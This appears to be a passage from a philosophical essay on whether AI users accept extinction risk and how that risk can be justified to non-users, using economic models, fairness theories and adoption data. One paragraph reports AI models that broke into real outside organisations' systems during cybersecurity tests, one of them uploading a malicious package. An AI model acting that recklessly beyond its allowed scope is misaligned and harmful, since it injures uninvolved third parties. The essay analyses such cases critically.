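B + V × f > V × r,

where B is her yearly gain in money, V is the value she puts on her life, f is the fall in her ordinary risk of death and r is the risk that AI adds. With r at 1 in 1,000, f has to be more than 0.08 percentage points. That is a little over a quarter of Ruth's ordinary risk. Her retired neighbour might have a 3% chance of dying each year, so for her a fall of about a thirtieth would be enough.

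In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) finds the same pattern with a fuller model, in which AI raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off risk of killing everyone. The largest risk worth taking depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and on whether AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year.

| Value of each further doubling of consumption | Largest risk worth taking, death rate unchanged | Largest risk worth taking, death rate halved |
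|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last doubling | 35% | 57.2% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 26.5% |

On the assumption in the middle row, even infinite consumption would raise the limit only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because the good that more consumption can do has a ceiling. This ceiling does not apply to longer lives, which are, in Jones's phrase, "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

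Bostrom gets much higher limits by assuming that superintelligence would cure ageing. People alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. If everyone instead kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching superintelligence, with a probability x that it kills everybody at once, then raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The limit is still 33% if success would add only 20 years. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may well die on the table, but refusing surgery isn't safe either.

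A patient can also wait for a better surgeon, so Bostrom asks how long a delay would be worthwhile if safety research kept lowering the risk. His answer is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high. For many settings, he finds that the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before releasing it fully, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

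These are the strongest numbers a defender of the acceptance claim has, and some people who dislike the conclusion dismiss them too quickly. Going without superintelligence would also lead to deaths. An 80-year-old who is told to wait 20 years for safer AI will probably die before it arrives.

But the case for hurrying depends heavily on AI being the only route to much longer lives. Bostrom notes that if we became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most people would live to see the launch anyway. He also expects systems just short of superintelligence to have little immediate effect on death rates, since new treatments must go through long clinical trials. So the early years of the gamble might bring the danger without much of the medical benefit.

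Changing the assumption about the danger can also reverse the result. Bostrom's simplest model and Jones's model of mortality both assume a single risk at launch. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which the risk keeps rising as AI makes the economy grow. For one set of parameter values, with growth of 30% a year, a government trying to maximise everyone's welfare would accept a long-run extinction risk of at most about 0.009%. If people are at all strongly averse to risk, faster growth hardly raises that limit.

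In *Full Speed Ahead*, a reply to Bostrom, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who is 58, belongs to an age group with more to gain from haste than most, but fears dying in an AI disaster before reaching 65. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic called the calculation technically correct but said it assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems. Others objected that people care about their children and about the world going on, as well as about their own lifespans. Bostrom replied that he would not, all things considered, endorse looking only at the interests of existing people, though that view may be part of a better one.

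The paper does discuss people's concern for their families. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers, and Bostrom thinks these preferences could roughly cancel out. That seems plausible for the timing of a launch, but it doesn't do much to address the wish that somebody should still be alive in 200 years.

The range of these answers matters more to the acceptance claim than any one of them. Depending on the model, the largest acceptable risk is 97%, 33%, 4.9%, 1.9% or a tiny fraction of 1%. Someone convinced by Bostrom's assumptions has a good reason to want superintelligence soon, but that isn't enough to show that Ruth is obliged to bear the risk, because benefits that depend so much on the choice of model are not obvious.

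### What the calculations leave out

All these calculations treat extinction as a large number of separate deaths. Jones acknowledges that the model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. Either way, an individual has a 10% chance of dying, but many people think extinction is worse, and for them the acceptable risks would be lower.

The usual defence of judging risks by their average outcome doesn't apply to extinction either. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a region that expects 400 road deaths a year without compulsory seat belts and 300 with them. Requiring seat belts will almost certainly save about 100 lives a year, because good and bad luck even out over so many accidents. A society that keeps choosing the option with the best average will therefore do well over time. Luck can't even out after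 a nuclear war or human extinction, so this argument doesn't justify risking extinction just because the average outcome is good.

Ruth's own figures are also less reliable for large risks. People reveal the value they put on their lives when they deal with small dangers, so her $10 million doesn't imply that she would accept a 50% chance of death for $5 million. For a risk of several per cent, she would probably want more than multiplying the risk by $10 million suggests.

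Jones finds that counting future generations makes the results more extreme in both directions. If their welfare counts almost as much as ours, the acceptable risk falls towards zero when AI only makes people richer, because there is so much future to lose. But when AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because a vast number of future people would live longer.

The sum also leaves out every death but Ruth's own, and harms that would leave her alive, such as losing her livelihood or living under a permanent dictatorship. It compares AI development with no AI at all, although a slower and safer programme might give her most of the benefits.

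### Dividing the costs in proportion to the benefits

Even if the total benefits outweigh the total risk, Klosko's condition of fair distribution still has to hold. Ruth could reasonably ask why she should bear as much of the danger as people who gain far more. Simmons and Taylor would both divide the burdens according to what each person gains.

Taylor illustrates this with two women, Joan and Roberta, who live in a society with public broadcasting. Each gets 10 units of benefit from it and pays 5 in tax, which looks fair. But Roberta loves hiking, and could have spent her 5 units on equipment worth 20 to her. Taylor thinks the cost of a scheme to a person should include what she could have had instead. On that view, broadcasting costs Roberta much more than it costs Joan, so the principle of fairness doesn't require Roberta to pay the same tax.

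What people could have instead of today's rapid AI development varies a great deal. Suppose a slower programme would give Ruth $1,500 a year instead of $2,000, while cutting her yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Her net position would be

- $2,000 − $10,000 = −$8,000 with fast development
- $1,500 − $1,000 = $500 with slow development.

So fast development leaves Ruth $8,500 a year worse off than the alternative. Her retired neighbour might be better off with fast development, because a treatment delayed by ten years may come too late for her. If the burden were a tax, the government could follow Taylor's rule and charge Ruth less than her neighbour.

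Nobody can divide the risk of extinction like that. Extinction would kill Ruth, her neighbour and the founder of an AI company alike, so everyone bears about the same risk however much they gain. Suppose the founder makes $1 billion a year from AI and values his life at $1 billion, a hundred times as much as Ruth values hers. The 1 in 1,000 risk costs him the equivalent of $1 million a year, a thousandth of his gains, while it costs Ruth the equivalent of $10,000 a year, five times her gains.

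Developers could try to make up the difference in money. Ruth would need more than $8,000 a year for her benefits to exceed her burdens. If each of the 340 million people in the United States gained and risked as much as she does, developers would have to pay about $2.7 trillion a year just to make the benefits equal the burdens, far more than it would cost to reduce the risk.

A defender might fairly object that Taylor applies the rule about proportions only to optional public goods, such as parks and museums. When justice requires a good, such as basic medical care, some people may have to contribute more than they get back. If AI is essential to national defence, perhaps Ruth can't insist on a proportionate return. But the usual reason for such exceptions is to spare people who are ill or poor. It would be strange to use the exception to justify an arrangement in which those who gain least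 bear the most relative to what they gain.

### Hansson's criterion

Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to have others endanger them, and asks when it is permissible to override that right. Risk analysts usually answer that it is permissible when the total benefits exceed the total risks, which would allow a factory to poison its neighbours as long as the whole country gained enough from its products.

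A stricter rule would allow people to impose a risk on someone only if she herself gained more from it than she lost. Hansson thinks this would stop almost all technology. He gains nothing when strangers drive through Stockholm, and their driving might kill him. Their driving is acceptable because he may drive too, and expose them to the same danger. Most people are better off with this exchange than without it.

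The exchange can also be indirect. One factory pollutes your air a little to make something you never buy, while another, far away, pollutes someone else's air to make something you use every day. Through long chains of such trades, a society's system of risk-taking can work to everyone's advantage. But Hansson doesn't think that is enough, because a society might protect its upper class from all danger and leave the hazardous jobs to its lower class, who would get lives only marginally better than they would have outside society. So his final rule is that nobody may expose a person to a risk unless the risk belongs to an *equitable* social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

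In one respect AI does fairly well by this standard. Hansson describes a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 people nearby a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, yet Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send in the repairman. The danger of extinction from AI resembles the release of the gas because it gives everyone the same small chance of death rather than singling anyone out.

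An exchange like the one between drivers is much harder to find here. AI companies expose Ruth to a risk of catastrophe, but she doesn't expose them to anything comparable, and they would be unlikely to let her. The defender could say that she is part of a wider exchange. She benefits every day from power stations, aeroplanes and vaccines that put other people at some risk, so perhaps it is her turn to bear a risk from which others benefit.

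That would be more persuasive if the risk were of the usual size. According to Hansson, the most common proposals for when a lethal risk becomes a concern are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. A 1% chance of death is 100 times that highest level, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times as high. Hansson is reporting what people have accepted, which may not be the right standard, and a technology that cured most diseases could justify a larger risk than a factory could. But going along with many tiny risks for the sake of other people's electricity and travel doesn't mean someone has joined a system that includes one this large.

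### Who gains from AI

Whether the system is equitable depends largely on who gets the benefits. Bostrom thinks the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, since they are likely to die sooner or have less to lose. Jones expects people on low incomes to accept larger gambles, because extra consumption is worth more to them. If they are right, giving priority to the worst off is a reason to move faster, and comfortable people who call for caution should take that reason seriously.

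The argument assumes that the worst off would actually receive the benefits. Suppose that after a successful launch only the richest tenth of the population could afford to live for 1,400 years, while the other nine tenths still had 40. Average life expectancy would be

0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years.

Judged by average life expectancy, the launch would be worthwhile at any risk of extinction below 77%. But for nine people out of ten, even a 1% risk would only lower life expectancy. Bostrom's models don't address this, because he sets aside the question of who would profit from superintelligence, though he notes that those who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionately.

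The study of 272 experts suggests that the benefits and dangers of AI are already unevenly distributed. The experts judged users and the public to be highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every kind of AI risk, and the companies that provide computing power and data to be only minimally vulnerable to most kinds. They placed developers in between, and held developers and governments chiefly responsible for reducing the danger.

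The panel's experts gave an 18% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 by concentrating power and distributing its benefits unfairly, and 11% with pragmatic precautions. One of them explained that "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits." These are opinions about exposure and the future, and don't measure anybody's income. Users also get many benefits that would not appear in a company's accounts, such as free translations and medical information. So the evidence doesn't prove that most people get an unfair share. But Hansson's criterion requires whoever imposes the risk to give sufficient reasons for exposing each person to it, and nobody has yet shown that the shares are fair.

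By contrast, people could fairly divide the burden of a fund for AI safety that collected 1% of what each person gains from AI. Ruth would pay $20 a year and the founder $10 million. Their payments, like the modified cars in Klosko's polluted territory, would make everyone a little safer, including them. If Ruth owes something for the benefits of AI, it is much easier to believe that she owes this $20 than that she owes anyone a 1 in 1,000 chance of her death.

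## People who never use AI

We can at least ask what Ruth accepted when she opened her account. Most people in the world have no account, and an AI catastrophe could kill them just as easily.

### How many people use AI

Estimates differ mainly because the sources count different things. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) counts people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot or an image generator, during the quarter. Microsoft estimates this from usage data its own software collects, adjusting for how many people in each country are online and how many use other companies' devices. On this measure, 17.8% of the world's working-age people used AI from January to March 2026. The Chinese technology news site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 18.8% for April to June. The table adds a figure for Thailand from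 the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

| Place | Working-age people who used generative AI, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 40.6% |
| United States | 33.0% |
| Global North (mostly richer countries) | 28.8% |
| Japan | 24.7% |
| Global South (mostly poorer countries) | 16.2% |
| Thailand | 13.4% |

The United Arab Emirates leads with more than 70%. Everywhere else in Microsoft's ranking except Singapore, users are still a minority.

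These figures cover only selected AI websites and apps, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). They leave out AI features inside other software and are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. They may also be too low. Microsoft puts American use at 31.3% in the first quarter, but 49% of American adults told Pew in February that they use chatbots. Pew's figure was higher even though its sample included older people, who are more likely to avoid chatbots.

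OpenAI counts active users of its own product. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports about 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million pay, including those on business plans. A weekly count misses people who use a chatbot now and then. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* estimated in October 2025 that ChatGPT had about 1.3 times as many monthly users as weekly ones, and that it accounted for four in five active users of the leading chatbots outside China. If both ratios still hold, the number of people outside China who use one of these chatbots in a month is about

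1.2 billion × 1.3 ÷ 0.8 = 1.95 billion.

This is only a rough figure. It leaves out China, and it may count people with several accounts more than once.

ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet and that 2 billion do not. Of these about 8.3 billion people, roughly six to seven billion don't use a chatbot in a typical month, and most of those non-users are online.

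### Why people don't use AI

Many people who never use AI have no way to. ITU puts internet use at 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, where only 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone. Worldwide, 82% of people in towns and cities are online, compared with 63% in the countryside. Internet use is also more common among people aged 15 to 24 (86%) than among everyone else (74%). Using AI also takes electricity and basic digital skills. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics for taking part in the AI economy.

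Suppose Amina grows maize in a village in Malawi and has neither electricity nor a phone. She has never been able to get a chatbot, so she has neither accepted nor refused one. If somebody described one to her, she might say she would love to have it, but that only shows what she would accept if someone offered it. Klosko thinks that when providers can withhold a good, people take on obligations only if they actively pursue its benefits, and Amina has pursued nothing. Protection from disease is certainly indispensable to her, but a chatbot can't be, because she has always managed without one.

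Martin, a bookbinder in Ruth's town, could easily afford a chatbot but refuses to use one because he thinks the companies are reckless. Under Klosko's alternative test, he must explain how he would manage without the good he rejects. He already manages without chatbots, but it is less obvious how he would manage without benefits that reach him anyway. If AI helps to keep his bank's software secure, a plan to keep his savings at home would be about as convincing as the plan to replace an army with one pistol. He could more plausibly say that programmers protected banks without general AI models until recently, and that he would put up with some extra fraud. If he later falls ill and asks for a drug that such a model discovered, his refusal will look less sincere.

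So Martin may owe something for a few benefits, probably through his taxes. But he easily passes the test for the effort to build ever more powerful systems, which is what he objects to most. If the world gave up those systems and their danger, he could explain exactly how he would live, because everybody lived without them in 2020.

Ruth's retired neighbour uses AI without knowing it. She rings her phone company about a bill, and an AI system that she takes for a man sorts it out in four minutes. Microsoft's figures wouldn't count her as a user. As with the program that checked her X-ray, she hasn't accepted AI's help, because she doesn't know she is getting it. She could do without it, since people used to answer the phone, although she might have to wait an hour.

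Ruth's brother has a three-year-old daughter, Clara. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and roughly 500 million children are younger than ChatGPT. Clara might be delighted with a talking toy, but she can't understand that a cooperative scheme provides it or that anyone might expect something in return. Parents can accept some risks for their children, such as the side effects of a vaccine, but only for the child's sake, and Clara's father opened his AI account to plan holidays. Clara does need health and security, so on Klosko's view she may owe a share of the work of providing them once she is old enough to contribute, but by then she will have lived with the risk for years.

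Someone who will be born in 2040 can't yet have accepted or received any benefits from AI. Philosophers disagree about whether extinction would wrong people who would otherwise have existed, since those people would never exist to be wronged. A permanent loss of human control is a clearer case of wronging future people, because they would be born into a world that humans no longer controlled as a result of risks other people had taken.

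### An argument from the people outside

None of these people has accepted the risk by using AI, and that leads to an argument that doesn't depend on what users have done:

1. Nobody can confine an AI catastrophe to the people who use AI.
2. Developers must therefore be able to justify the risk to everyone they expose to it, including non-users.
3. A user's acceptance can justify the risk to that user at most.
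4. So the fact that people use AI can't justify the risk on its own.

Some AI risks affect only the user. If a company sold an AI brain implant that occasionally killed the person wearing it, the company could describe the danger and let customers decide. Their acceptance would go far toward justifying the risk. An engineered pathogen, however, would infect people whether or not they used AI, and Martin's principled refusal to use it wouldn't protect him from a system that had escaped human control.

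A critic could point out that lesser disasters might hit users harder. If an AI-assisted attack shut down power grids across several continents, Amina's village would hardly notice until fertiliser and medicines stopped arriving, but then she would have less money to fall back on than Ruth. In any case, the first step requires only that a substantial part of the risk falls on non-users, and extinction would kill all of them.

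AI developers have already harmed outsiders on a much smaller scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

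The organisations had not agreed to take part. Some of them may well have been paying customers of AI companies, but cancelling a subscription wouldn't have protected them, because the break-ins came from the tests and not from anything the victims did with a product. We can learn little from these cases about how likely a catastrophe is, and a company can find the victims of a break-in and pay for repairs, which it couldn't do after an extinction. But they are real examples of developers' work harming outsiders, and a test can go wrong before a model has any users.

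#### Who is entitled to a justification

The second step is the most controversial. Someone who thinks that only total consequences matter will say that developers have to show that AI does more good than harm overall, but don't have to justify anything to Martin in particular. This is a serious position, but it can't support the acceptance claim. If good enough overall consequences justify the risk, it doesn't matter whether users have accepted it. Otherwise, non-users are entitled to a separate justification.

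The second step also doesn't give everyone a veto. If it did, one person could stop a town from building a hospital. Hansson and Steigleder both allow people to impose some risks on others who object, provided there are sufficient reasons. Martin is entitled to reasons that take his interests seriously, even if the decision goes against him.

A government might provide the justification. Parliaments sometimes approve chemical plants over the objections of people nearby, but those people at least had a vote and can go to court. If the US Congress openly debated the development of superintelligence and approved it, Martin would have a weaker complaint. But Congress doesn't represent Amina, who, like about 96% of the world's people, lives outside the United States. Besides, its authority would come from votes, and Martin's vote counts as much as Ruth's.

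#### Whether users can accept a risk for others

Suppose 30 households in a block of flats let a neighbour store fireworks in the cellar in return for a free display every summer. Their agreement doesn't help him justify the danger to the one remaining household, which refused the offer and sleeps directly above the cellar. That household could reasonably say that the other 30 were free to risk their own lives but not its children's.

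A defender might argue that when about two billion people choose a technology every month, their choice resembles a vote. But in a vote on the risk, people would have to be asked about it and those against it would have to be counted. Having an AI account doesn't show whether someone accepts or opposes the risk. Developers could still cite widespread use to Amina as good evidence that chatbots are useful, but they would have to explain why that usefulness to other people is a good enough reason to endanger her.

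The fourth step follows from the first three, but it leaves open whether something else, such as benefits to non-users or a legitimate public decision, could justify the risk.

### If every user had accepted the risk

Suppose all the objections about users fail, and every user has read the expert surveys, believes that AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, and freely signs a statement accepting that risk. Developers would still have to justify the risk to non-users, who have signed nothing. The table shows the expected number of deaths among non-users, calculated as 1% of the non-users in a world population of 8.3 billion.

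| Users who accept the risk | Everyone else | Expected deaths among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 7.1 billion | 71 million |
| 2 billion | 6.3 billion | 63 million |
| 4 billion | 4.3 billion | 43 million |
| 7.5 billion | 0.8 billion | 8 million |

The second row is probably closest to the present. In the last row, nine people in ten use AI and accept the danger, but the expected deaths among the rest are still about 8 million, or about 3 million using the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. Clara and roughly two billion other children couldn't sign even if every adult did.

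### What non-users gain

A defender can reply that AI is good for non-users on balance. An agricultural adviser might ask a chatbot about the blight on Amina's maize. AI may also make medicines cheaper and, through economic growth, raise the price of her crop. Clara could benefit from new treatments for the next 80 years. If non-users gain more than they lose, perhaps they owe a share of the burdens, or perhaps developers can at least justify the risk to them.

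In a note to the 1987 article, Klosko considers benefits that spill over to outsiders. In the example, community P maintains law and order, which spares neighbouring community Q the problems of having an anarchic society next door. Klosko holds that the relevant community usually consists of the people who benefit *directly* from a scheme, not those who receive only spillover benefits. Q's residents therefore don't owe P a contribution, although P's residents owe one another obedience to the law.

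This seems right in the ordinary case. P's residents obey their laws for one another's sake, and Q's residents pay for their own police. If P sent Q a bill for its courts, Q could give the same answer as the salesman who enjoys the flowerbeds in a neighbourhood where he works. Amina's position is worse than Q's, because P's courts don't endanger Q.

It is harder to say whether Q's residents are obligated when the spillover is enormous. If a tyrant plans to massacre both communities and only P's army keeps him out, Q's residents benefit from the army as much as P's do. Klosko's main argument is that a large enough benefit can obligate someone who was merely going about his business, and it isn't obvious why a border should change that. Klosko also leaves open whether a community must exist as such before anyone asks who benefits from the scheme. If it needn't, a defender could cite OpenAI's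 declared mission to benefit everyone and say that all of humanity is the community for AI development and that non-users benefit directly.

I think a defender can consistently say this, but the rest of their case becomes much harder to make. The benefits would have to outweigh the burdens for the typical person, who doesn't use AI. Both would also have to be fairly distributed across the world, and Klosko holds that people's obligations dissolve once a scheme begins to fail that test. Working-age people in Singapore are now about four times as likely to use AI as those in the Global South, while extinction would kill people in both places. People who don't use AI can still benefit from it, for example through a cure. But the scheme's members have to prove that it is fair, and Klosko also releases individuals from obligation if a good can't be shown to benefit them enough.

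The more modest reply, that the benefits help to justify the risk to non-users, is more promising. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, roughly 95% of them in Africa. If AI helped to end it, the average person among the 1.2 billion in the region most affected would avoid a yearly risk of death of

0.95 × 600,000 ÷ 1,200,000,000 = 0.000475, or about 1 in 2,100.

The superforecasters estimate that AI adds an extinction risk of about 1 in 20,000 a year. If they are right, ending malaria would save Amina from nearly ten times as much danger as AI added. The experts estimate an added risk of 1 in 2,500, in which case she would gain slightly more than she lost. If the added risk is 1 in 1,000, she would lose about twice as much as she gained. AI could also lead to other cures, so some of the poorest non-users could quite possibly gain more from it than Ruth does.

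If so, developers could give Amina a good reason for exposing her to the risk. But AI hasn't ended malaria yet, and researchers might end it with specialised tools or a slower, safer programme. The reason also wouldn't depend on anyone's acceptance, since Amina's chance of dying from malaria is the same whether Ruth keeps her subscription out of enthusiasm or habit.

Amina could also object that nobody asked her permission. If a stranger invested her savings without asking, she could complain even if the investment was likely to pay off. A defender might answer that developers can't ask billions of people individually, and that a doctor may treat an unconscious patient for the patient's own good. But the doctor acts for that patient, while AI companies act largely for their customers and investors. And unlike the patient, Amina can say what she thinks, so governments and international bodies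 could ask people like her.

### Planes overhead

Martin has never flown, but planes pass over his workshop every day, and one could crash into it. Nobody asked for his consent to this risk, or to the risks from other people's lorries, gas pipes and power stations. Ordinary life would be impossible if everyone who might be hurt had to agree first, so a defender of AI can fairly ask why it should need a better justification than an airline does.

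One reason is the size of the risk. Suppose falling aircraft kill ten people on the ground each year in a country of 340 million, so the average resident's annual risk is 1 in 34 million. The superforecasters' estimate for AI is about 1,700 times as high, and a 1% risk spread over ten years is 34,000 times as high. A plane crash also leaves almost everyone else alive, and they can mourn the dead and make planes safer.

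The risk from aircraft is part of an exchange, like the risk from traffic in Hansson's example. Martin could fly over other people's houses tomorrow, and he already gets parts for his machines by air freight, but he exposes AI developers to no comparable risk. This difference matters less for Amina, who will probably never fly or drive. It is reasonable to expect her to tolerate planes mostly because they are so unlikely to hit her.

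Compensation differs too, because nobody would be left to claim it after an extinction. If a plane destroys the workshop, Martin or his family can claim from the airline's insurers. In countries that joined it, the Rome Convention of 1952 makes the operator of a foreign aircraft liable for damage on the ground, even without proof of carelessness. This means that the people underneath don't have to pay for damage caused by other people's travel.

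People impose some very large risks on outsiders. Nuclear weapons endanger countries that have none, and greenhouse gases threaten low-lying islands whose inhabitants emit very little. These risks are closer in scale to AI's than the risks of air traffic are. But people in those places have objected for decades, with good reason, so a defender can't use these cases to show that imposing such risks is acceptable.

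### What developers might owe non-users

If AI development continues, developers could compensate non-users before or after any harm occurs. Paying afterwards would work for a break-in, but hardly for a catastrophe. At $10 million per life, a disaster that killed a million people would require $10 trillion in compensation, far more than an AI company could be expected to pay.

Paying in advance would mean compensating people for the risk itself. At the same value of life, a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would require $10,000 per person, or $60 trillion a year for six billion non-users, which is about half of what the world produces. On the superforecasters' figures, it would be $500 each, or $3 trillion. Economists often use a lower value of life in poor countries because people there can afford to pay less for safety. That would reduce the bill, but only because endangering Amina would require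 less compensation than endangering Ruth, which is a good reason not to do it here.

Compulsory insurance would be more practical for disasters short of extinction, though it could not compensate anyone after extinction. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, owners of American nuclear reactors must carry private insurance and contribute to a common pool after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion. A similar fund for AI could pay victims of a cyberattack or an outbreak quickly, without making each of them prove which laboratory had been careless. Insurers could also charge careless laboratories more, if they could identify them.

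Lowering the risk would help every non-user. Amina wouldn't need a phone or a bank account to benefit, and Clara and the people born in 2040 would be safer too. Even Martin, who would refuse a free chatbot, would welcome the lower risk. Withholding this benefit would also be hard to justify, since the panel of 272 experts thought that cheap precautions could remove much of the danger. Amina could gain nearly as much from AI with those precautions in place, so her gains can't be a reason to skip them.

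Developers could also give non-users a share of the profits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue for something like this because so many people contributed to the knowledge behind AI. Exposure to the danger is a separate reason, and it applies even to people who contributed nothing. The share would have to take a form each person could use. A free subscription would be worthless to Amina, who has no electricity, and for Martin it would be another benefit he never asked for. Amina might prefer vaccines, a power line or cash, while Clara's share could go into a fund until she grows up.

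If AI earned $3 trillion a year and a tenth of that went to six billion non-users, each would get $50. That would buy Martin a meal out, but it might be a month's income for Amina, who could be glad to have it and still think the gamble is terrible. If she sent the money back in protest, she would be in just as much danger, so developers can't treat the payment as a substitute for making AI safer.
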